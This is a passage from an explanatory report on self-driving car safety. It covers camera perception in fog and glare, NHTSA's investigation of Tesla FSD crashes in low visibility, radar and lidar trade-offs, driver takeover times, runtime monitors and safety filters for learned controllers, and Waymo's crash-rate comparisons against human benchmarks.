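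Movement gives another clue. If the image of the car ahead grows from 30 to 33 pixels in one second, the two cars will touch about ten seconds later if the closing speed stays the same, whatever the car's real size. A neural network learns from examples how to combine such clues, without programmed formulas. It can also learn to label each part of the space ahead as occupied or free. A camera-only car has no sensor that measures whether a lane is empty, so the network has to infer this from what an empty lane usually looks like.

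### What fog, glare and dirt remove

Fog scatters light on its way to the camera. The share of an object's contrast that survives over a distance *d* is roughly

e^(−3*d*/*V*),

where *V* is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. When visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres ahead keeps about 22% of its contrast. If the software can then make out only 25 of the car's 30 pixels, the size formula puts it at 60 metres instead of 50. If the outline disappears altogether, there is nothing to measure.

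Each camera pixel has a maximum reading. Glare from a low sun can push both the road and the car ahead to that maximum, making them indistinguishable. Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates this problem. The name suggests that the network uses raw sensor readings instead of a processed picture. That could recover detail lost in processing, but not detail the sensor didn't record because it was saturated.

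Dust has much the same effect as fog but can appear within a second, behind a lorry or in a gust. Dirt on the lens is easier to detect because it stays in one place in the image while the scene moves.

### Why the network stays confident

A typical classifier computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. With only two answers, "vehicle" and "free road", the probability of free road is

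e^(free score) / (e^(free score) + e^(vehicle score)).

An invented example shows how less information can produce a confident wrong answer. On a clear day, a car scores 6 for "vehicle" and 1 for "free road", which gives a 99% probability of a vehicle. In fog the car's edges fade, so the vehicle score drops to 1, while the even grey patch resembles empty tarmac and raises the other score to 4. The network now gives a 95% probability that the road is free. The formula has no "cannot tell" option unless engineers add one, and the 95% is reliable only for images like those used in training. Fog is one of the covariate shifts described earlier.

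Engineers can train a network to discount bad parts of an image. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, multiplied each camera feature by

α + (1 − α)*R*,

where *R* is the estimated reliability of that part of the image, from 0 to 1, and α was normally 0.2. A region with *R* = 0 therefore keeps a fifth of its strength. The difficulty is estimating *R*. When the network learned it only as a by-product of finding objects, the estimates could make detection worse. Park and colleagues instead labelled whole images as clean, mixed or noisy, and compared image features with lidar and radar data from the same scene. Only a vehicle with all three sensors can collect such training data.

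### Nine crashes and a late warning

NHTSA began investigating FSD in poor visibility on 17 October 2024. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four Teslas had crashed after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. Fortune (2024), citing an agency database, reported that the car was a 2021 Model Y.

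On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the stage after a preliminary evaluation.

| | Preliminary evaluation (PE24031), October 2024 | Engineering analysis (EA26002), March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9, with six more incidents to examine |
| Deaths and injuries | One death, one injury | One death, one injury |
| Alleged problem | FSD does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | FSD does not detect that its vision is degraded and warn the driver appropriately |

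As the last row shows, NHTSA has shifted its focus to whether FSD can detect poor camera visibility early enough for the driver to respond.

Tesla introduced a system for detecting degraded vision when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the second stage, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, this system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

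Tesla submitted its report on the fatal Arizona crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after the crash, and started work on an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD's vision was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

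Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The title suggests an argument for radar, but it is weak evidence without the text. Tesla asked for more time on eight of the requests, including the ones about this document and about driver engagement. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September.

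By early December 2026, there was no sign of a recall or of an end to the investigation. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. Tesla has meanwhile kept changing the software. Version 15, released in November, adjusts how the car chooses its speed in bad weather, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article labelled as AI-generated.

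A more sensitive system would cause more false alarms. On the same day as the July letter, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking that covered 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). In the letter, the agency asks which updates since April 2023 reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether they also made FSD miss more real hazards.

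### Would radar or lidar help?

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has dismissed lidar as unnecessary, according to Newsday. His main technical argument is that sensors can give conflicting readings, and the software then has to choose which one to rely on. The argument has some force. If a camera and a radar each missed 1% of obstacles and each reported an obstacle in 1% of clear scenes, independently of each other, they would disagree in about 2% of scenes.

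| Rule | Obstacles missed | Braking on a clear road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1% | 1% |
| Brake if either reports an obstacle | 0.01% | about 2% |
| Brake only if both do | about 2% | 0.01% |

Neither simple rule is better than the camera on both counts. A car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. Older car radars were prone to triggering such braking because they could hardly tell a bridge over the road from a stopped lorry beneath it.

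The case for more sensors is strongest in bad conditions. If fog raises the camera's misses to 50% but leaves the radar's at 1%, a car that responds when either sensor detects an obstacle misses 0.5% of obstacles, compared with 50% for the camera alone. Disagreement between the sensors is also useful. If the radar detects a vehicle where the network reports free road, the car has a reason to slow down that a camera-only car lacks. Musk once wrote in a private message that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but held that no satisfactory radar was available, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which summarises a report by the electric-car site Electrek.

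Lidar is less clearly a remedy for fog, because its light has to travel to the object and back. When visibility is 100 metres, only about 5% of the light survives the fog on the round trip to a car 50 metres away, and the signal also weakens with distance as it would in clear air. Droplets also reflect some of the light straight back to the sensor, which creates false points. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists both effects among the reasons lidar detection deteriorates in fog, rain and snow. Radar passes through fog with little loss because its waves are much longer than the droplets are wide.

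Recent tests give qualified support for radar in bad weather. In *RADE-Net*, Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026) trained a radar-only detector on K-Radar, a set of Korean driving recordings that includes fog, rain and snow. It did 16.7% better than the data set's original radar detector and beat several lidar detectors in bad weather. Two of the team work for Infineon, which sells radar chips. The team acknowledges that radar data in its usual form contains very few points per object, especially for pedestrians and cyclists.

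Park and colleagues used the same recordings to test whether cameras add anything to lidar and radar. Simply adding a camera to two existing detectors helped in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped little or made them worse. With the reliability estimate described above, the camera raised accuracy by up to 7.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Of the 58 recorded sequences, 28 had partly blocked camera images. Another nine had images so obscured that no objects were visible, so a camera-only detector could not have found any, however well it was trained.

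Park and colleagues compared four versions that all included lidar and radar, so they didn't test cameras alone. They also measured detection in recordings, not driving. A fair test of Tesla's choice would send otherwise identical cars through the same fog, with and without radar, and count both missed obstacles and needless braking.

More sensors would not correct a bad decision either, such as that of the Waymo car that detected a flood and drove into it.

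### How long a driver needs to take over

A person supervising FSD often has to notice a mistake without being alerted, then decide what to do and do it within seconds, whereas Waymo's remote assistants wait until the car requests help.

In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated driving and found that they took just under three seconds on average to make their first response. Drivers were slower with a phone in their hand or their eyes on another task. They were faster when the warning included a sound or vibration, which makes the removal of Tesla's chime harder to justify. Individual times vary widely. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph, with no emergency, they took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

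At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second and needs about 70 metres to stop with hard braking of 6 m/s². If the driver can see 100 metres ahead, that leaves 30 metres, or one second, to notice an obstacle and react. A driver who needs 2.7 seconds could travel at no more than about 49 mph, and one who needs six seconds at no more than about 31 mph. If the software recognises fog and slows the car, it therefore protects against late warnings as well as poor detection.

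Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to respond to a hazard. Trent Victor and colleagues, working with Volvo, had drivers supervise a very reliable driver-assistance system on a test track for 30 minutes. The car ahead then pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits and reminders had kept their eyes on the road. Many evidently expected the car to avoid the object.

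### Fewer mistakes, worse supervision

Drivers' attention also declines as they gain experience with driver assistance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT followed 20 drivers for a month, ten of whom had a Volvo that kept itself centred in its lane. By the end, drivers using that feature were more than twice as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as looking at a phone or taking their hands off the wheel.

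This creates a problem for a system that improves but still needs supervision. The average distance between crashes is

miles between dangerous mistakes ÷ share of mistakes that the driver misses.

Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and the driver misses one in 1,000. The car then crashes once every 100,000 miles. A new version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver, who no longer expects any, misses one in ten. The car still crashes once every 100,000 miles, although the software makes a hundredth as many mistakes. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would correct the old version about 120 times a year and the new one about once.

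Real drivers may not lose attention that fast, and if they missed only one mistake in 50, the new version would be five times safer than the old one. The calculation depends on the share of mistakes that drivers miss, which Tesla has not published. NHTSA asked for this figure indirectly by requesting all of Tesla's research on how quickly drivers using FSD react when they need to intervene.

Low sun that blinds the camera can also dazzle the driver, so the driver is not an independent backup. Even a driver who can see well has no direct way of knowing that the software has stopped detecting the car ahead.

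Tesla's publicity may make drivers less watchful. NHTSA questioned the company about 15 public statements, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". When a driver asked whether he could text while using one version, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver making espresso with FSD engaged. The agency wants Tesla to say whether each example implies more automation than the car has.

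### Tesla's reply and its crash figures

Tesla's first answer is that it monitors the driver with a cabin camera that checks where the person is looking. The car warns inattentive drivers and suspends their use of FSD if they are repeatedly inattentive. Tesla strengthened such checks in Autopilot, its older driver assistance, through a recall of about two million cars in December 2023. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the changes were enough. A gaze camera can detect a driver who is reading messages, but it would have registered the 21 drivers on Volvo's test track as attentive.

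Tesla's second answer is statistical. In November 2025 it reported about five million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged in North America, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. This sevenfold difference is large enough to make some real benefit plausible. But the figure measures FSD and its supervisor together, so it can't be used to determine how either would do alone.

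The two groups also differ in their cars, roads and drivers. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, examined Tesla's earlier figures, in which Teslas using Autopilot appeared to have 43% fewer crashes than Teslas driven without it. Autopilot was used more on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile, and after he adjusted for this the advantage shrank to 10%. The same correction would probably be smaller for FSD, which also works on city streets. Drivers can still switch FSD off when the weather looks bad, so the hardest miles are counted as human driving.

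The count of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have caused under-reporting. Tesla includes a crash in its statistics if FSD was active within five seconds of the impact, whereas NHTSA's July letter uses 15 seconds. If a driver took control ten seconds before a collision, the crash would count only under NHTSA's definition.

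Outsiders can check little of this. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas had been stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported the same kind of redaction in federal records of further deaths.

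Even a complete overall crash rate would be of little use for judging fog, because the average can be low while the rate in rare conditions is high, as in the earlier storm example. The nine crashes can't be converted into a rate either, because nobody has published how many miles FSD drives in such conditions. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by visibility.

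## Monitors and safety filters: overruling a learned controller

Software can do part of a supervising driver's job many times a second. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether a controller's inputs or outputs are within expected limits, and a safety filter replaces an action that would break a safety limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such checks alongside testing and formal verification, because neither testing nor verification can guarantee that a learned system will meet only situations its designers anticipated.

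### A simple controller behind a complex one

In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller proposes an action and a monitor checks it. If the check fails, a simple, verified controller takes over. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, and the surrounding software lets it move items but not add, change or delete any. Checking the order takes one pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, a slower program that has been proved correct sorts the list instead, so the final list is always right.

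Driving offers no such check, because there is no single correct steering command. In Sha's solution, the monitor predicts the state the command would lead to and rejects the command if the simple controller might be unable to recover from that state.

For example, if a learned controller is driving at 20 m/s towards a stopped lorry and its backup can only brake, at 6 m/s², the backup needs 33 metres to stop. The monitor has to switch before the gap shrinks to that. If it switches at 30 metres, the vehicle hits the lorry at about 6 m/s even though the backup works perfectly. A weaker backup that brakes at 3 m/s² would have to take over at 67 metres, often in situations that the learned controller could have handled.

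Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe the same limitation in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The complex controller can operate only in states from which engineers can prove the backup can recover. The paper's design for mobile robots switches between several backups to widen that range of states.

The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement, according to Sha. Its normal flight software is complex, while its secondary controller uses the older 747's control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years by 2008. The normal software should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

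The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it takes over at 33 metres and hands back at 34, the two controllers may alternate several times a second. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, warn that such alternation can make a system unstable. One remedy they list is hysteresis, which here would mean handing control back only at a much larger gap, such as 45 metres. They tested their own design on a small rover and on a pendulum that has to balance upright. The neural network and the safety software ran in isolated parts of one computer, so that a crash or cyberattack in the network's part could not disable the safety software.

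Isolation doesn't help if both controllers make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicated software can share design faults, which is a reason to give the backup different algorithms or sensors.

### Boilers, junctions and cars

| | Everyday controller | Monitor | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler | Thermostat or learned heating controller | High-limit control with its own sensor | Burner switches off |
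| Junction | Signal timing software | Conflict monitor | Flashing red |
| Car | Learned driving software | Software that judges whether the learned part can cope | Rule-based driving software |

Hot-water boilers had this protection long before machine learning. One control turns the burner on and off to keep the water at its normal temperature. A second, the high-limit control, stops the burner if the first fails and the water gets too hot. According to the National Board, an organisation of North American boiler inspectors, the second control would never operate under normal conditions. Wisconsin's state regulator, DSPS, requires the high-limit control to have its own sensing element and switch, so a bad reading that misleads the heating software does not disable the limit. Some limits need a manual reset, so the boiler stays safely off and the rooms get colder until somebody visits to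 reset it.

Engineers can also prevent a learned controller from choosing dangerous actions at a junction. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the phases follow a fixed order and the policy sets only the length of each green. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) uses a fixed five-second clearance interval between phases. Neither measure replaces the conflict monitor described earlier.

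NVIDIA supplies the Mercedes-Benz CLA with a learned driving system and a conventional safety system that run in parallel. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an evaluator switches to "a simpler, safer guardrail system" when confidence is low, according to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026). This works only if the confidence estimate is sound. In the previous section's fog example, the network was 95% confident that an occupied road was free. NVIDIA does not state in its announcement how often the conventional system intervenes. The product is driver assistance, so the driver is a further check.

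### How far to stay behind the car ahead

A monitor needs a precise limit to check, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) provides such limits for driving. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as a set of rules from which collision avoidance follows as a mathematical theorem. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced the rules, which formalise a driver's legal duty of care. According to the paper, they do not guarantee that a car will never be in an accident, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop the others from hitting it.

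The minimum distance behind another car is

*d* = *v*ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*_min) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_max).

Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *v*_f is the front car's. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b*_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than *b*_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance, which gives the rear car extra room. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that assuming the worst case removes the need to estimate what other road users intend.

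With both cars at 20 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 3 m/s², *b*_min = 4 m/s² and *b*_max = 8 m/s², the distance is

10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres.

If a wet road cuts the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the third term rises to 77 metres and the required distance to about 62 metres. The front car would probably brake less hard on a wet road too. If its maximum braking fell to 6 m/s², 54 metres would be enough, but it isn't safe to assume this because the car ahead may have better tyres.

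A filter that still assumes the car can brake at 4 m/s² on the wet road will let it follow at 43 metres. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 11 m/s, or 39 km/h. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies only to a car that can brake as hard as assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for a car following another and for two cars heading towards each other in the same lane, but such proofs cannot establish how well a car's tyres grip on a given day.

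A car that always assumes the worst grip has to leave a gap of 62 metres at 20 m/s, or about three seconds. In dense traffic other drivers will move into that gap, and the car then has to slow down to reopen it. This gives the maker a reason to assume better braking, but the maker has to defend that assumption in its safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

### Shields

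A shield is a safety filter that removes unsafe actions from the controller's choices. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software computes the shield once, before training, from a model of the environment and a written rule. The examples are small grid worlds where the rule is to stay out of lava or avoid a pursuer.

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a shield to a simulated car on a motorway. The car can accelerate, brake, change lane to either side or do nothing, and the shield enforces a gap of 20 metres. If the car is 21 metres behind a slower one, accelerating or doing nothing would break the rule, so the controller has to brake or move to a free lane. A 20-metre gap suits that simulator, but under the assumptions above, the RSS formula would require more than twice as much for a real car at 20 m/s.

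The shield's model also has to predict how other road users will move. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) calls accurate and robust motion prediction essential to shielding. Sensor delays are another problem, because a gap in traffic may have closed by the time the shield checks it. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops shields that allow for such delays and calls them the first such shields for collision avoidance in realistic driving simulators.

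*Reinforcement Learning with Dual Safety Policies for Energy Savings* (2023) describes a trial of this type of filter by the Chinese company Gridsum in a five-floor commercial building with about 200 workers. Every 12 minutes, a learned controller proposed settings for the heating, and a second network predicted whether they would leave any room too cold. If so, the software searched for settings that passed the check and used the best of them, or ran the system at maximum power if none passed. The indoor temperature missed its target in 34.64% of cases without safety measures and 9.58% with them. Those measures also included a penalty in the reward, so the filter accounts for only part of the improvement.

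Most of the remaining misses occurred just after the heating came on, when no permitted action could warm the rooms fast enough. The filter also learned its check from data and was right in a little over 90% of cases, so it did not provide the kind of guarantee a verified shield does.

### Barrier functions

A shield suits a short list of actions, but steering and braking vary continuously. A control barrier function gives each state a safety margin *h*, which is positive while the car is safe. The filter then requires

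*h* at the next step ≥ (1 − γΔ*t*) × *h* now,

where Δ*t* is the length of a step and γ sets how fast the margin may shrink. With γ = 3 per second and steps of 0.1 seconds, the margin must keep at least 70% of its value at each step. A car 2 metres from the edge of the road may get 60 cm closer in one step, while a car 20 cm from the edge may get only 6 cm closer. If the proposed command breaks the condition, the filter substitutes the permitted command closest to it.

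Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025), in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, deliberately stopped training a driving policy early and tested it on simulated cars 16 cm long. In 30-second runs on four road layouts, the policy hit the road's edge an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 times without the filter, and never with it. Each check took less than 25 milliseconds. The filter only guards against hitting the road's edges, not other vehicles. Xu and colleagues add that a sudden narrowing of the lane may leave no command that satisfies the filter's condition. A row of cones across a lane is one example of such a narrowing.

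Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, used a full-size electric car. Their margin is the car's smallest distance from the edge over the next 12 seconds, assuming it steers as well as possible against a worst-case disturbance. A neural network estimates it from the car's motion, the shape of the road and the grip of the tyres.

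The researchers told a professional driver to try to leave the track. The car's centre of gravity stayed on the track in every session, at speeds of up to 20.8 m/s and close to the limit of grip. The filter kept it there by changing the driver's commands 84.1% of the time while the car was moving, and near the edge it often steered the opposite way from the driver.

In simulation, Sahin and colleagues gave the filter the wrong value for grip:

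| Actual grip | Grip assumed by the filter | Trials in which the car left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |

The fourth row shows the wet-road problem in a barrier-function filter. The filter overestimated the grip, intervened too little and let the car enter states from which it could not recover. Underestimating grip was less dangerous on a slippery surface but still hazardous, because the filter's corrections were suited to a car with less grip than the real one had.

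The real car drove only on dry ground, with assumed values between 0.80 and 1.00, so it was never tested with the errors at which the simulated car failed. Sahin and colleagues also treat their margin as uncertified, because a neural network only approximates it. A filter like this can protect a car well, but it is not the simple, verified backup that Sha had in mind.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

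These filters check an action against an estimate of the scene, and that estimate may be wrong. A monitor can therefore also check whether the input resembles the software's training data. Nesti and colleagues mentioned this check as a possible trigger for the backup but did not test it.

One method compares the estimates of several networks trained separately for the same task. On a clear day, five networks might estimate that the car ahead is 49 to 51 metres away. In fog, their estimates might range from 35 to 80 metres, a sign that they may be unreliable. But networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer.

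Another method measures distance from the training data. A network reduces each image to a list of numbers, and the monitor calculates how far this list is from those of the training images. Fog over the whole image increases the distance a lot. A raised hand or a folded-out stop arm covers few pixels and may hardly increase it, even though either one changes what the car should do.

Conformal prediction turns either measure into an alarm with a known error rate. Engineers set aside *n* familiar scenes and calculate a strangeness score for each. If *k* of them score at least as high as a new scene, the new scene gets the value

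*p* = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

If four of 999 stored scenes are at least as strange as the new one, *p* is 0.5%. An alarm that sounds when *p* is 1% or below will sound in at most 1% of familiar scenes on average. This limit holds only if those scenes come from the same conditions as the stored ones, and there is no guarantee of how many unfamiliar scenes the alarm will catch.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar scenes are rare. Take one that catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes and gives a false alarm in 1% of familiar ones, and let one scene in 10,000 be unfamiliar. Among a million scenes, the counts are:

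| | Scenes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about one in 106. If the car assesses one scene a second, an alarm goes off about 36 times an hour. If a fleet of 1,000 cars sent every alarm to remote assistants, they would receive about 600 requests a minute, while the hypothetical team in the San Francisco example could answer 40.

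The same detector is much more useful in a storm. If 30% of scenes are unfamiliar, about 98% of its alarms are correct. A monitor could therefore treat a single alarm as a reason to slow down slightly and a run of alarms as a reason to stop. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove nearly all false alarms only if the errors were independent. Successive images show almost the same scene, so an odd billboard that sets off one alarm will probably set off the next two.

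### Adaptation during use

A monitor restricts the controller when conditions are unfamiliar, whereas adaptation is meant to restore the controller's performance by changing the model while it is in service.

A simple form adjusts how a vision network scales its inputs. Many networks use

(contrast − average contrast) / typical spread.

If the average contrast is 40 and the spread is 10, a car's edge with a contrast of 60 gets the value +2. In fog that cuts every contrast to a quarter, the edge has a contrast of 15 and gets −2.5, so the network treats it as blank. If the software recalculates the average as 10 and the spread as 2.5, the edge gets +2 again. Recalculating needs no labelled examples and takes seconds, but it cannot recover an outline that has vanished completely.

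The same mechanism can go wrong. While the car waits behind a plain white lorry, the average might fall to 2 and the spread to 0.5. When the lorry drives off, ordinary tarmac with a contrast of 5 gets +6 and may look like an obstacle. Adaptation is riskier still when a network uses its own confident outputs as training labels, because the network that was 95% sure the road was free in fog would learn to be even surer.

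The controller in the Gridsum building kept learning in service. It used 6.5% less energy than the old controls in its first week and 15.0% less in its last. The weather may explain some of that improvement, because the first week was 0.4 °C colder outdoors than its comparison period and the last was 1.1 °C warmer. The filter also kept learning, using the same thermometers as the controller, so a faulty thermometer would have given both of them wrong readings.

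*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates the safety filter, or shield, by relearning the model of the environment used to compute it. The paper compares this shield with one computed from the true model, which a real controller never has. Until the learned model becomes accurate, the shield may permit dangerous actions or forbid safe ones.

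Any such update also produces a controller that nobody has tested. Ullrich and colleagues object that retraining makes earlier validation obsolete, and their objection then applies within minutes of the controller leaving the factory. Engineers can limit how far the parameters move, keep the tested version in memory as a fallback, and exclude the safety filter from the adaptation.

Sahin and colleagues' filter takes the current grip as an input, so it adapts without changing its parameters. In simulation, a version built only for a grip of 0.92 let the car leave the track in every trial at grips of 0.4 and 0.6. The version that received the correct grip kept the car on the track at every level tested from 0.4 to 2.0. Engineers can test a filter like this over the whole range in advance, but the car needs a reliable measurement of grip. The earlier table shows how much an error of 0.2 can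 matter.

### Rules that nobody wrote

A filter enforces only the rules it has been given. A robotaxi that passes a loading school bus with nobody in its path can keep every distance that RSS requires, so a collision rule would not have prevented Waymo's violations in Austin. A following-distance rule also does not stop a car from driving into a flood, because there may be no car ahead.

Engineers can add a rule that the car must stop for a loading school bus, but the monitor then has to determine whether the bus's signals are on. If the monitor uses the same vision software as the controller, it will let the car pass whenever that software misses the stop arm.

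Rules can also conflict. A stationary car satisfies most rules against causing a collision, so a collision filter would not have moved the robotaxis stopped at San Francisco's dark traffic signals. A rule against blocking ambulances would sometimes require a car to move, but if an ambulance comes up behind a car stopped for a school bus, the car cannot obey that rule without breaking the one against passing the bus. Engineers have to decide in advance which rule takes precedence.

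## Crash rates and safety cases: how Waymo argues that its cars are safe

Tests of a safety filter show how one component behaves, but a company that puts driverless cars on public roads has to argue that the whole system is safe enough. Waymo compares its cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers, using miles the cars have already driven. It also prepares a safety case before each release, which has to cover software that has hardly been on the road.

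### 271 million miles against a human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its Safety Impact Data Hub, Waymo compares the number of crashes on these miles with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
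|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals are calculated from Waymo's crash counts (about 3, 80 and 183) as if the benchmark were exact. The benchmark is an estimate, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The difference is greatest at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, 96% fewer than the 404 expected from the benchmark. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found the same reduction after 56.7 million miles, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%. The reduction is only 48% for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

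Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed papers. One of the researchers, Trent Victor, led the Volvo test-track experiment described earlier. Outsiders can repeat the calculation because the crash data come from reports that NHTSA requires and Waymo publishes its mileage.

To build the benchmark, the researchers divide the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles that such vehicles drive in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They then give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. Finally, they multiply the human injury crash rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.5, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

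Waymo counts each of its cars that crashes, so the benchmark must be based on crashed vehicles, not crashes. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's figure with the 1.9 makes its cars look almost twice as bad as they are.

### Studies by insurers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of every crash that operators of driverless cars had reported to NHTSA and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or "maybe" for 159 of the 736 crashes.

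Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles with no driver on board. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%). For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The agreement is weaker in individual cities. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues' rates imply 76% fewer injury crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer. The two analyses cover different periods and use different benchmarks. Human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles according to IIHS and 6.71 according to Waymo. IIHS averaged over the whole urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo weights its benchmark to better match where its cars drive, but this makes the result depend more on a model.

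The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with drivers of recent models, Waymo still had 86% and 90% fewer, so newer vehicles explain little of the advantage. Because Waymo took part, the study is less independent than the one by IIHS.

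### Company reports, empty cars and missing roads

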